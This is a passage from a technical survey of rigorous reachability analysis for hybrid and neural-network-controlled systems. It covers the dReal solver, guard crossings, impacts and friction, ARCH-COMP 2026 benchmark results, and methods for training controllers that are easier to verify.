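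The result is either "safe" or "δ-unsafe", which correspond to unsat and delta-sat respectively. "Safe" covers only the chosen number of switches and time limits, so a system that is safe for ten switches may fail at the eleventh. By contrast, CAPD's proof for the Rössler system covers all future time.

dReal's website demonstrates dReach on a bouncing ball with air resistance. The example tests whether a ball released from rest at 5 metres or higher can be falling at a height of at least 0.45 metres after five bounces. dReach unrolls ten switches, one at each impact and one at each peak, and dReal returns delta-sat with a starting height of about 8.72 to 8.73 metres. This run used δ = 0.1, so the weakened formula accepts a final height as low as 0.35 metres.

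The example also shows how easily a formula can differ from the intended system. The model file on the website makes drag proportional to the square of the speed, with a coefficient of 0.1, but the formula printed below it makes drag proportional to the speed, with a coefficient of 0.45. In the version Kong and colleagues published, the drag term has the wrong sign in both modes, so air resistance speeds the ball up. A delta-complete solver can't detect such a mistake, because its answer concerns only the formula it receives.

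Gao, Kong and Clarke tested the method in 2013 on 18 formulas from hybrid systems. The largest came from a model of atrial fibrillation, a heart disorder, and had 55 switches, 280 differential equations and 616 variables. dReal took about five and a half hours to solve it. The 280 equations are 56 copies of a system of five, one copy per stage, so the test shows that dReal could handle many switches but doesn't show that it could handle hundreds of interacting quantities. dReal returned delta-sat for this formula and for every other formula with more than 82 equations. It returned unsat for only four formulas, each in less than eight seconds. The experiments therefore show that dReal could find candidate runs in large formulas, but they include no safety proof for a large formula.

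Formulas grow quickly when several hybrid systems interact, because the standard encoding lists every combination of their modes. Bae, Kong and Gao (2015), in *SMT Encoding of Hybrid Systems in dReal*, added a way to describe each component's equations separately. For two connected water tanks and three switches, this cut the solving time from 22,688 seconds to 8, with no other speed-ups used in either case.

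Kolárik (2024), in *Boolean Satisfiability Modulo Differential Equation Simulations*, judges that solvers of this type remain far from handling industrial problem sizes, and that their usual benchmarks involve only simple switching logic. Kolárik also questions the value of proofs about the exact solution of a model's equations, because engineers often design a model by watching it in a simulator, and the exact solution may not be the behaviour they intended. Kolárik's alternative solver therefore proves statements about the simulator's output. This allows larger problems but offers no protection against discretization exploits, because the energy that Euler's rule adds to an oscillator would count as part of the model's behaviour.

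### What the current version can still check

The latest release of dReal is 4.21.06.2, whose number suggests June 2021. It was still the version listed on the Python package index in October 2026. The current version appears to have lost support for differential equations. The README lists neither CAPD nor any other differential equation solver among the required packages, and no command-line option concerns differential equations. The README contains no notice that the developers removed the feature, but anyone who wants to use dReach will probably need an older version.

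Some proofs about differential equations don't require solving them. A Lyapunov function is positive everywhere except at a target state, where it is zero, and decreases along every trajectory, which shows that the system approaches the target. A barrier function is negative on all starting states, positive on all unsafe states, and decreasing wherever it equals zero, so no trajectory can go from a starting state to an unsafe one. The chain rule gives the rate of change of either function directly from the equations of motion, so the conditions are ordinary inequalities, which the current dReal can check.

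Consider an oscillator with friction, x' = v and v' = −x − v, and the candidate V = x² + xv + v². The chain rule gives

V' = (2x + v)·v + (x + 2v)·(−x − v) = −(x² + xv + v²) = −V.

Away from the origin, V is positive and therefore always decreasing. To confirm this, an engineer asks dReal for a counterexample, a state other than the origin where V' ≥ 0. None exists, but dReal weakens the condition to V' ≥ −δ, which every state with V ≤ δ satisfies. dReal can therefore return delta-sat for any δ, even though V is a valid Lyapunov function.

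The engineer can avoid this by excluding a small disc around the origin. Outside a disc of radius 0.1, V is at least 0.005, so with δ = 0.001 the only correct answer is unsat. If x and v each range from −1 to 1, that answer proves that every trajectory starting with V below 0.75 enters the disc, but it doesn't prove anything about the motion inside the disc.

The proof doesn't depend on where V came from, so a program can propose candidates by trial and error or train a neural network to represent one. *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* (2020) uses dReal to check candidates that combine Lyapunov and barrier conditions. If dReal returns delta-sat, it also returns a region of states, and the method samples points from that region where a condition fails or nearly fails. A learning program can use such points to improve its next candidate. The conditions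 may actually hold at some of these points, so it helps to train candidates to meet them with a margin well above δ.

dReal also accepts a neural network with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, written as a formula. However, each input appears in many terms of the formula, so the dependency problem widens the interval bounds, and dReal may have to split the box many times before it can return unsat.

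## What happens when motion is interrupted by impacts or switches?

dReach adds new variables to its formula for every jump. A flowpipe tool instead has to propagate a whole set of states through the jump, which is often the hardest part of the computation.

Each mode of a hybrid system has its own differential equation and an invariant, a condition that must hold for the system to stay in that mode. A guard is the set of states at which the system may or must switch, and a reset rule gives the state just after the switch. A bouncing ball needs only one mode. Its invariant is that the height is never negative, its guard is height zero with downward velocity, and its reset multiplies the velocity by, say, −0.8.

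Under must semantics, a system switches as soon as it reaches a guard, while under may semantics it can also stay in its current mode for as long as the invariant holds. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, note that most simulators use must semantics and most reachability tools use may semantics. A safety proof under may semantics also covers a system that must switch, but the reachable set is larger because it includes states reached only by switching later than the system does.

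### Crossing at different times

A ball dropped from a height between 4.9 and 5.1 metres lands after 1.00 to 1.02 seconds. At 1.01 seconds it is within about 10 centimetres of the floor, but depending on its starting height it is either still falling at 9.9 m/s or already rising at 7.7 to 7.9 m/s. A box defined by one range of positions and one range of velocities that covers both cases also contains a motionless ball 5 centimetres above the floor. None of these drops can produce that state at that time, but a solver that continues from the box has to follow it too.

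A solver following a single trajectory only has to find one crossing time. CAPD's Poincaré maps extend this to small sets, and they work well when every state in the set crosses cleanly and soon.

Some states may miss the guard. If a trajectory only grazes the guard, an arbitrarily small change determines whether it switches, and computing more digits may never show which happens. A sound tool has to keep both outcomes. In general, algorithms can approximate the behaviour of such a system from outside or from inside, but no algorithm can do both, so an enclosure may never converge to the true set.

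Switches at known times are much easier to handle. In the 2026 competition's power-grid problem, a fault starts and ends at fixed times, so Geretti and colleagues recommend three ordinary computations in a row instead of a single hybrid computation.

### Ways across a guard

The direct method intersects every segment of the flowpipe with the guard. With steps of 0.002 seconds, the ball's first landing spreads over about ten steps and produces about ten pieces. These pieces rarely have the shape that the tool stores. For example, a zonotope cut by a plane is usually no longer symmetric, so the tool has to enclose it in a new zonotope, which includes states outside the piece. Each piece then needs its own flowpipe. If every piece produced ten pieces at the next bounce, there would be 100,000 after five bounces.

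The usual remedy for this explosion is clustering, which merges the pieces into one convex set or box. Althoff and colleagues warn that clustering introduces its own wrapping effect, and that the error can grow very quickly. They cite a method that measures the error each merger would add and then looks for the smallest number of groups, which is a graph-colouring problem.

Chen and colleagues avoid cutting the set by shrinking the domain of its Taylor model, meaning the range of starting states and times. In one of their examples, the starting state a lies between −1 and 0.01, the time t between 0 and 0.8, and the state is

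x₁ = −5a + at + [−0.1, 0.1],

x₂ = at − t² + [−0.1, 0.1].

The guard is x₁ ≤ x₂. Substituting the formulas cancels the a·t term and leaves t² ≤ 5a + 0.2. Since a is at most 0.01, t is at most 0.5. Since t² is never negative, a is at least −0.04. (The paper prints −0.4, which is valid but looser.) The range of a is now about a twentieth of its original width, and the polynomial is unchanged.

The new domain is still a box, so it keeps combinations that violate the condition, such as a = −0.04 with t = 0.5, and the result contains states outside the guard. Chen and colleagues reduce this excess by converting the set to a zonotope or polyhedron, intersecting that with the guard and converting back. In their tests on hybrid models, handling guard crossings took between a quarter and just over half of the computing time.

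*Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Guard Sets* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2020) reviews several alternatives. One method maps the set directly onto the guard, as a Poincaré map does, but it needs a bound on the time in which all the trajectories cross. If part of the set misses the guard, the tool has to go back to cutting. Another method rescales the equations so that only one time step touches the guard, so there are no pieces to merge. A third takes everything the system can reach during the crossing interval as the crossing set. This is simple and works for a single trajectory, but is often too loose for a large set. Dividing the interval into short slices tightens the result but again produces many pieces.

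Many methods accept only flat guards. Kochdumper and Althoff's method handles curved ones by first shrinking a box around the crossing and then substituting the guard's equation into it. For the guard y = 2x², with x between −1 and 1 and y between 0 and 2, the result is exactly the set of points (x, 2x²). If the guard is not a polynomial, the method replaces it with a Taylor polynomial plus an interval that covers the error. The method loses tightness mainly in the initial box, which discards any relation between the coordinates that the guard doesn't impose.

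This method computed a spacecraft's crossing of a circular guard in 0.93 seconds. An older method that covers the circle with polytopes took 4.96 seconds, at similar precision. On a gene-network model with 12 variables, this method took 9.2 seconds and gave a much tighter set than an earlier method, which took 130 seconds on another machine. With 24 variables, this method took 35.6 seconds, while the earlier method ran out of memory.

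A user can also split the starting set before the run. Smaller sets take less time to cross a guard, and fewer of them straddle its edge, but the tool has to track more sets.

### Two competition problems

The 2026 ARCH competition included a predator–prey model,

x' = 3x − 3xy, y' = xy − y,

whose solutions circle around the point (1, 1). The guard is a circle of radius 0.161 around that point. The system starts at y = 1 with x between 1.288 and 1.312, and the tools follow it for 3.64 time units, about one cycle.

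The correct answer follows from the quantity x − ln x + 3(y − ln y), which stays constant along every solution. All the solutions cut through the bottom of the circle. Only those that start below about x = 1.289, roughly a twentieth of the starting set, also clip the top. A tool must therefore report that some solutions cross the guard twice and others four times. The box around all the final states must also have an area below 0.01. All four tools that propagate sets met these conditions:

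| Tool | Time in seconds | Area of the final box |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 1.6 | 0.00009 |
| CORA | 9.6 | 0.0089 |
| DynIBEX | 21 | 0.00065 |
| Ariadne | 81 | 0.00025 |

JuliaReach was the fastest and gave the tightest bounds. It split the starting range of x into five intervals, then checked which parts of the flowpipe did not lie strictly outside the circle. CORA's final box was about 100 times as large as JuliaReach's and only just within the limit. CORA used Kochdumper and Althoff's guard method together with linearization, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the excess came from the guard method. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, proved in 1.7 seconds that an equivalent quantity is constant, but did not prove anything about the crossings.

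The problem is also milder than a typical guard crossing. The equations are the same inside and outside the circle and the state does not jump, so a tool that confuses the two groups would miscount the crossings but still enclose the motion correctly.

In the competition's second hybrid problem, a spacecraft approaches a space station. The model has four variables, for position and velocity in a plane. The craft starts in a box 50 metres wide in each direction, about 900 metres behind the station and 400 to one side. It switches controllers 100 metres behind the station. It may abort at any moment between minutes 120 and 150, then drifts without thrust until minute 200. The tools must prove that the final approach stays inside a cone and below 3.3 metres per minute, and that a drifting craft cannot hit the station. The speed limit was originally 3 metres per minute, until a counterexample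 showed that the spacecraft could exceed it.

CORA finished in 37 seconds, JuliaReach in 61 and DynIBEX in 141. Ariadne did not finish. The abort guard is geometrically simple, just a range of times, but it is permissive, so the craft may switch or continue at any point in the half hour. With steps of 0.2 minutes, an abort can begin in any of 150 steps. Ariadne created a new branch for each possibility and had no way to merge them. JuliaReach clustered the branches and enclosed position and velocity separately, while CORA covered them with the intersection of several zonotopes.

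Ariadne had failed for the same reason six years earlier, as Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues reported in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (2020). That year Flow* finished an easier version, in which the craft started at rest, in 8.9 seconds. It was not run on the predator–prey problem because it did not support switches that must happen immediately.

### Impacts without end

A rigid impact changes the velocity instantaneously by a finite amount. The velocity is therefore not the integral of any bounded acceleration, so no box can pass a Picard test on a step that contains the impact. Tools instead run the test up to the guard, apply the reset, and restart from the resulting state.

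This works as long as the time between impacts doesn't shrink toward zero. Suppose a ball falls from 5 metres and keeps 80% of its speed at each bounce. The first fall takes 1.01 seconds, the flight after the first bounce takes 1.62, and every later flight lasts 0.8 times as long as the one before. The tenth impact comes at 8.0 seconds and the twentieth at 9.0, but the first fall and all the flights add up to only 9.09 seconds, so the ball bounces infinitely often before then, which is called Zeno behaviour. A tool that processes the bounces one at a time can never compute where the ball is at 10 seconds.

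Moggi and colleagues (2018) attribute the ball's Zeno behaviour to modelling impacts as discrete events. They define "safe reachability", which gives a superset of the states that a system can reach in finite time, even if the system has Zeno behaviour. For the ball, this superset has to include lying still on the floor, a state that no finite number of bounces produces.

Engineers can avoid both the jump and the Zeno behaviour by replacing the rigid floor with a stiff spring and a damper. The acceleration is then finite, and the ball eventually stays in contact. But if the spring's stiffness is a million newtons per metre, a 1 kg ball touches it for only about 3 milliseconds, so the solver needs very short steps. The chosen stiffness also may not match that of the real floor.

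### Friction and the choice of solutions

Dry friction makes the equation itself discontinuous. Take a block on a level floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3. While it slides, friction slows it at 2.94 m/s², whatever its speed. When its velocity v changes sign, so does the friction:

v' = −2.94 for v > 0, v' = 2.94 for v < 0.

A block that starts at 1 m/s stops after 0.34 seconds and stays where it is. In a simulation using explicit Euler with a step of 0.1 seconds, the block never stops. Its velocity falls to 0.118 m/s, overshoots zero to −0.176 m/s, and then keeps alternating between these two values. On average, the simulated block moves backwards at about 3 centimetres per second, although nothing is pushing it.

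A differential inclusion repairs the equation by allowing a set of rates instead of a single one:

v' ∈ F(v), with F(0) = [−2.94, 2.94] and the single values above elsewhere.

At rest, friction can take any value up to its limit, so it can hold the block still. Qian and Platzer's elementary argument still gives an enclosure, because it requires only a bound on the rates. If v₀ + [0, h]·F(R) lies strictly inside R, no solution can leave R during the step. But the enclosure is loose. For a block at rest, the possible accelerations span [−2.94, 2.94] m/s² at every step, so the velocity bounds widen by 0.294 m/s in each direction every 0.1 seconds, although the block never moves. To prevent this, a tool has to use the fact that friction opposes motion, for instance by treating sliding forwards, sliding backwards and sticking as three modes.

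Complementarity conditions describe contact without listing modes. If g is the gap between two bodies and N is the force pressing them apart, then

g ≥ 0, N ≥ 0, g·N = 0.

The bodies can't overlap, the contact can't pull, and a force acts only when the gap is closed. Similar conditions describe friction. A simulator solves the conditions for all contacts together at each time step, but they still implicitly define separate modes. For motion in a plane, each contact can be open, sticking, or sliding in either direction, so eight contacts allow up to 4⁸ = 65,536 modes. A set of states may span many of them.

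The conditions may also have several solutions. For example, a rigid block that exactly fits between two rigid vertical walls falls if the walls don't press on it, but friction holds it up if they press hard enough. The walls' horizontal forces on the block cancel however large they are, so the laws of motion and friction permit either outcome, and the rigid model doesn't determine which occurs. The same problem arises when a gripper holds an object, unless the model also describes how hard the fingers squeeze.

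Simultaneous impacts cause a similar ambiguity. Suppose two 1 kg balls, each moving at 1 m/s, strike a resting 2 kg ball from opposite sides at the same moment, without losing energy. The middle ball ends up moving left at 0.37 m/s if a simulator resolves the left collision first, and right at the same speed if it resolves the right collision first. *Contact aware Control of Dynamic Manipulation* describes simultaneous impacts with friction as extremely sensitive and poorly understood. It models the velocity during an impact with a differential inclusion that allows the contacts to be resolved in any order, and adds that even a block sliding into a wall can have more than one outcome. A sound enclosure must contain every outcome the model permits, whereas a simulation produces only one at a time.

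### Contact problems that tools have enclosed

The rigorous examples are small. Chen and colleagues enclosed the motion of a bouncing ball, modelled with four variables, over 3 units of time. The computation took 0.8 seconds without air resistance, 2 seconds with constant drag and 8 seconds with a nonlinear drag law. Ariadne failed on the nonlinear case.

For robots, the closest work concerns a single contact. Tang and Althoff, in *Formal Verification of Robotic Contact Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, model a robot in contact as a hybrid system with time delays. They use a new method for crossing guards to verify that a robot is safe around people even in constrained collisions, where the person's body cannot move away. They say that existing methods could not do this. Liu and Althoff use a planner that verifies possible fail-safe manoeuvres while the robot is working, before each new motion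 command. The planner uses reachable sets to show that the forces between human and robot stay within limits.

*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) compares such a model with measurements. Two three-jointed robots each hit a rigid plate five times at each of seven speeds between 0.1 and 0.25 m/s, which gave 70 recordings of 2,000 measurements each. An optimizer then chose the model's parameters and the smallest disturbance sets for which the reachable set contained every measurement. The disturbance sets cover errors both in the motion and at the moment of contact.

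The model has two modes and five variables: height, vertical velocity, contact force, horizontal position and tilt. It treats the contact as a spring with a damper and ignores external forces in the other directions, so it includes no rigid impacts or friction. The fit guarantees only that the model covers the recorded runs, so a harder collision or a different surface could fall outside it.

None of these enclosures involves a walking robot or a hand that grips an object at several points. Researchers have used Lyapunov methods, with complementarity conditions for impacts and friction, to verify simple models of a walking robot and a balancing one, but those proofs do not compute a flowpipe. *Reachable Sets for Control and Planning* uses reachable sets to plan how two robot arms turn an object, and demonstrates the plans on real hardware, but it presents the sets as building blocks for planning,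 not as proved bounds. Establishing whether anyone has computed a validated flowpipe for several frictional contacts at once would require a deeper search of the research on legged robots and grasping.

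## Can a learned controller be checked, or trained, against enclosures?

Research on learned controllers mostly studies smooth motion without contact, with a neural network supplying the control inputs. The network reads the state at fixed times, for example every 0.1 seconds, and the machine holds the network's output constant until the next reading (called sample-and-hold). The body keeps moving between readings, so a proof of safety has to cover those intervals too.

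A verifier handles each control period in two stages. It first computes a set that contains every output the network can give for the states in the enclosure at the time of the reading. It then adds the held output to the system as extra variables whose rate of change is zero, and computes a flowpipe up to the next reading, usually in several smaller steps. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) alternate these two stages in their tool DiffReach.

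### Why separate bounds grow

Both stages can be exact and the enclosure can still grow without limit. Take a body whose velocity equals the control input, x' = u, with the policy u = −x and a reading every 0.5 seconds. Each period halves x. If x starts between 0.9 and 1.1, the output lies between −1.1 and −0.9. A verifier that keeps only these two intervals has to allow x = 1.1 together with u = −0.9, although the policy never produces that combination. It obtains

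[0.9, 1.1] + 0.5·[−1.1, −0.9] = [0.35, 0.65],

while the true range is [0.45, 0.55]. The width has grown from 0.2 to 0.3 instead of shrinking to 0.1. After ten periods the enclosure is about 11.5 wide, and the true states are within 0.0002 of each other.

More frequent readings make this worse. Each period of T seconds between readings multiplies the width by 1 + T, so over five seconds the width grows by a factor of 58 with readings every 0.5 seconds and by a factor of 131 with readings every 0.05 seconds.

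The remedy is to write the state and the output in terms of the same variable, as Taylor models and zonotopes do. If x = 1 + 0.1a, with a between −1 and 1, the output is −1 − 0.1a and the state after one period is exactly 0.5 + 0.05a.

A real network is not linear, so the verifier encloses it between parallel lines. Suppose the policy is u = −tanh x, a network with a single neuron. For x between 0.9 and 1.1,

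tanh x ∈ 0.7584 + 0.421·(x − 1) + [0, 0.0033], up to rounding.

Substituting x = 1 + 0.1a gives an enclosure about 0.160 wide after one period. The true width is 0.158, and using separate intervals would give 0.242.

### How the tools keep the link

CROWN, a method for bounding neural networks, extends this idea to many layers. It encloses each neuron between two straight lines, then works backwards from the output, replacing each layer by its bounds until it has linear lower and upper bounds on the output in terms of the network's inputs. Working backwards usually gives tighter bounds than enclosing the layers one by one from the front, because it accounts for how later layers combine the neurons.

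CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines these linear bounds with Flow*'s Taylor models of the motion. Its developers call the combination symbolic, meaning that the output remains a function of the state. Shen and Chou, however, list CROWN-Reach among tools that typically convert the Taylor model to intervals before they bound the network. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a tool can compute the linear bounds over the box formed by those intervals and then substitute the Taylor model into them. The bounds would be looser than necessary, because the box includes states outside the Taylor model, but the output would still be a function of the state. DiffReach avoids the box by passing the Taylor model's linear part directly into CROWN. It also requires the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so that the output is again a Taylor model.

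CORA passes a polynomial zonotope of the state through the network layer by layer, so it can keep both the linear part and some of the nonlinear part of how the network's output depends on the state. JuliaReach bounds the network with ordinary zonotopes, which keep only the linear part and treat the rest as error.

The fourth tool, *immrax* (2024), began as a library for interval analysis. It tracks the lower and upper limits of a box in each variable, which turns a system of n variables into one of 2n. A single trajectory of the larger system then bounds every trajectory of the original that starts in the initial box. The larger system is itself a differential equation, so the bound is rigorous only if the tool also bounds the error in solving it. immrax runs on graphics processors and can differentiate its bounds with respect to the network's weights, so the bounds can be used in training.

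Interval bounds are fast to compute but lose much of the link between the state and the controller's output. On a quadrotor model, Shen and Chou found that immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but its bounds were much looser and became infinite for up to 95% of the starting sets. A newer immrax method follows a polytope around a central trajectory and, like DiffReach, uses CROWN with equal slopes for the upper and lower bounds.

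### The 2026 competition

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on neural network control systems (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 benchmarks. The organizers ran all four tools on the same hardware. The systems have between 2 and 12 state variables, and the networks have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. For example, the cruise control network has five layers of 20 neurons, and the quadrotor network has three layers of 64.

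Some benchmarks come with several controllers or settings, which makes 23 instances in all. At least one tool proved the required property for 14 of them, and tools refuted it for another 7. No tool has yet proved or refuted it over the full starting set for the remaining two, a spacecraft docking problem and a pole balanced on a cart. The table gives the verdicts and times in seconds for most of the continuous-time instances.

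| Instance | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 | proved, 0.12 |
| Cart with rotating weight, sigmoid network | 4 | proved, 4.7 | proved, 7.1 | proved, 0.15 | proved, 0.04 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 | refuted, 0.03 |
| Unicycle | 4 | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | proved, 7.1 | – |
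| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 4 | undecided, 5.6 | proved, 67 | proved, 825 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | undecided, 9.5 | – |
| Airplane | 12 | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 | refuted, 1.9 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided, 95 | – | undecided, 7.5 | – |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | proved for a smaller set, 227 | undecided, 6.5 | – | – |

Eight other instances concern an aircraft collision-avoidance system that works in one-second steps. Tools proved three and refuted five. The pilot may respond to each advisory with any of several accelerations, but the tools tested only fixed rules, such as always choosing the middle one, so the three proofs don't cover every response the specification allows.

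The quadrotor results depend heavily on how a tool represents sets of states. CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting box one hundredth as wide in each uncertain variable.

The pole on a cart is hard to verify even though it has only four variables. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so a verifier has to bound the network's output 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this frequency makes the bounds grow. CORA succeeded only when the starting range of each variable was reduced to 40% of its original width.

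For the docking problem, Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the station. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's enclosure itself grew uncontrollably even though the simulated motion looked stable. JuliaReach proved the property when the range of starting velocities was half as wide.

CORA and JuliaReach confirm a refutation by computing an enclosure of the run that breaks the rule. CROWN-Reach relies on a simulated run, but CORA also refuted every instance that CROWN-Reach refuted.

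### Proofs about a slightly different system

The benchmarks are differential equations, but the competition also defines discrete-time versions of them using forward Euler, the same rule that adds energy to the oscillator. A proof about a discrete-time version applies only to the motion computed by the Euler formula, which can differ from the body's actual motion.

For the single pendulum, the difference can change whether the controller passes. The pendulum's angle must be at most 1 radian from 0.5 seconds onwards. Suppose it starts at 1.175 radians, moving outwards at 0.2 radians per second, and the controller produces a constant acceleration of −2.2 radians per second squared. The true angle at 0.5 seconds is exactly 1 radian, which meets the limit. Ten Euler steps of 0.05 seconds give 1.0275 radians, which doesn't, because each step uses the velocity from its beginning. If the pendulum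 were accelerating towards an obstacle, the same lag would make the discrete version look safer than the real one.

immrax changes the system in another way. It currently supports only continuous feedback, so it treats the network as if it updated its output at every instant. This can hide a failure. With x' = u and u = −25x, continuous feedback brings x quickly to zero. If the controller reads x every 0.1 seconds and holds its output, each period multiplies x by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and the oscillations grow.

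The opposite happened on the single pendulum. The other three tools proved that the sampled controller meets its specification, while immrax found that under continuous feedback a run from a corner of the starting set misses the deadline. A verdict on one type of feedback therefore doesn't establish the same verdict on the other. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues had already noted disparities on this benchmark and on one about controlling a rigid body's orientation in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). The 2026 results table lists immrax's verdict on the orientation benchmark as a refutation, but the accompanying text describes it as a proof.

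### Training a controller that is easier to verify

One benchmark compares two controllers for a navigation task in which a small robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal. One controller was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to increase its reward, and the other was trained on sets of inputs. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach's time fell from 135 seconds to 22, and the number of pieces it needed fell from 640 to 25. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

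In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) surround the observed state at each training step with a box that represents possible sensor errors, and enclose the network's outputs over that box in a zonotope. The training objective moves the zonotope's centre towards actions with a higher expected reward, as in ordinary training, and penalises the logarithm of its width. The penalty makes the policy respond less to small changes in the observation, which also leaves less for a verifier to overestimate.

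Across the benchmarks, Wendl and colleagues could verify the resulting policies for sensor errors up to nine times as large as with the other training methods. They also computed a guaranteed lower bound on the total reward under all permitted errors. Training against particular simulated attacks helped against those attacks but did not improve this bound over ordinary training.

The drawback is a more cautious policy. When sensor errors are small or absent, the version with the strongest guarantees can earn less reward than the ordinary one, and on a quadrotor that moves only vertically it reached its goal more slowly. Training it on that task took 2.8 seconds per ten epochs, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary version. A version that also propagates sets through the critic, the network that estimates future reward, took 7.9 seconds.

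During this training, enclosures cover only the networks. The environment receives the single action at the centre of the zonotope and returns one next state and one reward. If an ordinary simulator computes that state and reward, its stepping errors can still affect what the policy learns. CORA encloses the motion only when it checks the finished policy.

In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) build the training objective from bounds on the motion and use no separate reward. At every training iteration, CROWN computes a box around the states at each time step. The objective rewards boxes that approach the goal and penalizes large volume and overlap with obstacles. In one comparison, two policies moved a unicycle in almost the same way, but the one trained with a higher penalty on volume had much tighter bounds, so a policy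 can become easier to verify with little change in its behaviour.

Another term encourages the boxes to stop changing, so that one eventually lies inside its predecessor. This happened at step 23 in one run, which proves that the modelled unicycle never leaves the previous box. That box is about 5.5 units long and 1 wide, whereas the goal region is 1 by 1, so the proof shows that the unicycle stays near the goal, but not that it stays inside it.

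These proofs cover only discrete-time models. The modeled unicycle moves in a straight line at each step and then turns, although a real one would turn while moving. It travels more than 9 units in 24 steps, an average of at least 0.38 per step, past obstacles about 1 unit across. The boxes bound its position only at the steps, so it could cut across the corner of an obstacle between steps without the check detecting it.

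Shen and Chou's method closes this gap by differentiating through a continuous-time flowpipe. The training objective for a controller is its error in following a reference motion plus a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the flowpipe's total width. Early in training, the bounds can be so wide that the penalty gives no useful direction, so training starts with short time spans and gradually lengthens them. In tests with 1,000 random starting sets per task, the enclosures became substantially tighter and performance fell only slightly. But on quadrotor runs five times the standard length, 42% of the continuous-time enclosures became infinite. Splitting the starting set reduced this to 24%.

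Even here, the tracking term comes from an ordinary differential-equation solver, and the penalty depends only on the flowpipe's width, so a policy could in principle gain from a simulation error while its flowpipe stayed narrow. To remove that incentive, the objective would have to score the policy by its worst result within the flowpipe. That objective would, however, reward any fault in the verifier that made the bounds too narrow.

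### Repairing a controller that fails

If a finished controller fails the check, retraining it may correct one mistake and introduce another. ReachECO, the method Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues present in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), changes only the decisions that prevent a proof. It works with networks that divide the state space into cells and choose one fixed action in each. The verifier cuts every enclosure along the cell boundaries, so each piece has one known action and the network's output doesn't need to be bounded. This preserves the link between state and action but can produce many pieces.

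The decision that caused a crash may have come several periods earlier, since a car already going too fast can't avoid a collision by braking. ReachECO follows the enclosures forward until one reaches an unsafe state or a state from which ReachECO has found no escape. It then looks for other actions that would keep every possible successor safe. If there are none, it goes back one period and searches again. Finally, a constraint solver looks for a single action in each cell that satisfies all the repairs together and stays close to the original policy. The enclosures also cover the motion between readings.

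For a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers. It proved that the repaired controllers would not hit the car in front at any future time from about 96% of the starting states in the tested region where a collision is avoidable. The mean reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861, probably because the original controllers were losing reward through collisions. Fine-tuning with a safety-based reward for 200,000 further time steps produced no controller that was safe in every test.

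The method also flagged a simulated car's controller that had caused no violation in 1,000 sampled runs, because the controller's enclosure touched an unsafe state after three control periods. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells, which took 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. The sampled runs almost never visited several of these cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original controller would have failed there or the enclosure was too loose.

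## What do enclosures cost in time, looseness and dimension?

When an enclosure is too loose to settle a question, the user can shorten the steps, raise the order or divide the starting set, but each of these usually takes more computing time. The best evidence of how much more comes from the 2026 ARCH competition for nonlinear systems, in which six tools took part. The developers chose the seven problems together, and each team chose its own tool's settings. Geretti and colleagues do not rank the tools, because the choice of problems may favour some of them. An independent evaluation confirmed that the results are repeatable.

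The times therefore show what experts can achieve. For a stiff chemical reaction, CORA's team set one precision parameter by hand for each version of the problem, and JuliaReach's team changed the error tolerance partway through two of its runs. On the hardest version, JuliaReach took 3,810 seconds in the 2025 competition and 217 seconds a year later, mainly because of better settings. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that their own tool, Flow*, is also sensitive to its settings.

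Small differences in running time mean little. On the mildest version of the reaction, DynIBEX took the same number of steps and reached the same bounds in both years, but its running time rose from 522 to 831 seconds.

### A larger starting set

The Laub–Loomis model of enzyme reactions shows what happens as the starting set grows. Each of its seven variables starts within W of a central value. The tools follow the system for 20 time units and must show that the fourth variable, x₄, stays below 4.5 for the two smaller sets and below 5 for the largest. The table gives the computing time and the width of the final bounds on x₄.

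| Tool | W = 0.01 | W = 0.05 | W = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 24 s, 0.004 | 99 s, 0.029 | 299 s, 0.21 |
| CORA | 9.3 s, 0.004 | 17 s, 0.042 | 248 s, 0.060 |
| DynIBEX | 12 s, 0.01 | 29 s, 0.40 | 1,820 s, 2.07 |
| JuliaReach | 1.1 s, 0.003 | 0.7 s, 0.019 | 0.9 s, 0.031 |

When the starting set was ten times as wide, DynIBEX took about 150 times as long to compute its enclosure and CORA took 27 times as long. DynIBEX also lost most of its precision. With the largest starting set, x₄ starts in a range 0.2 wide, and CORA's enclosure shows that the true final range is at most 0.060 wide. DynIBEX's final range is 2.07 wide, so at least 97% of that width is overestimation.

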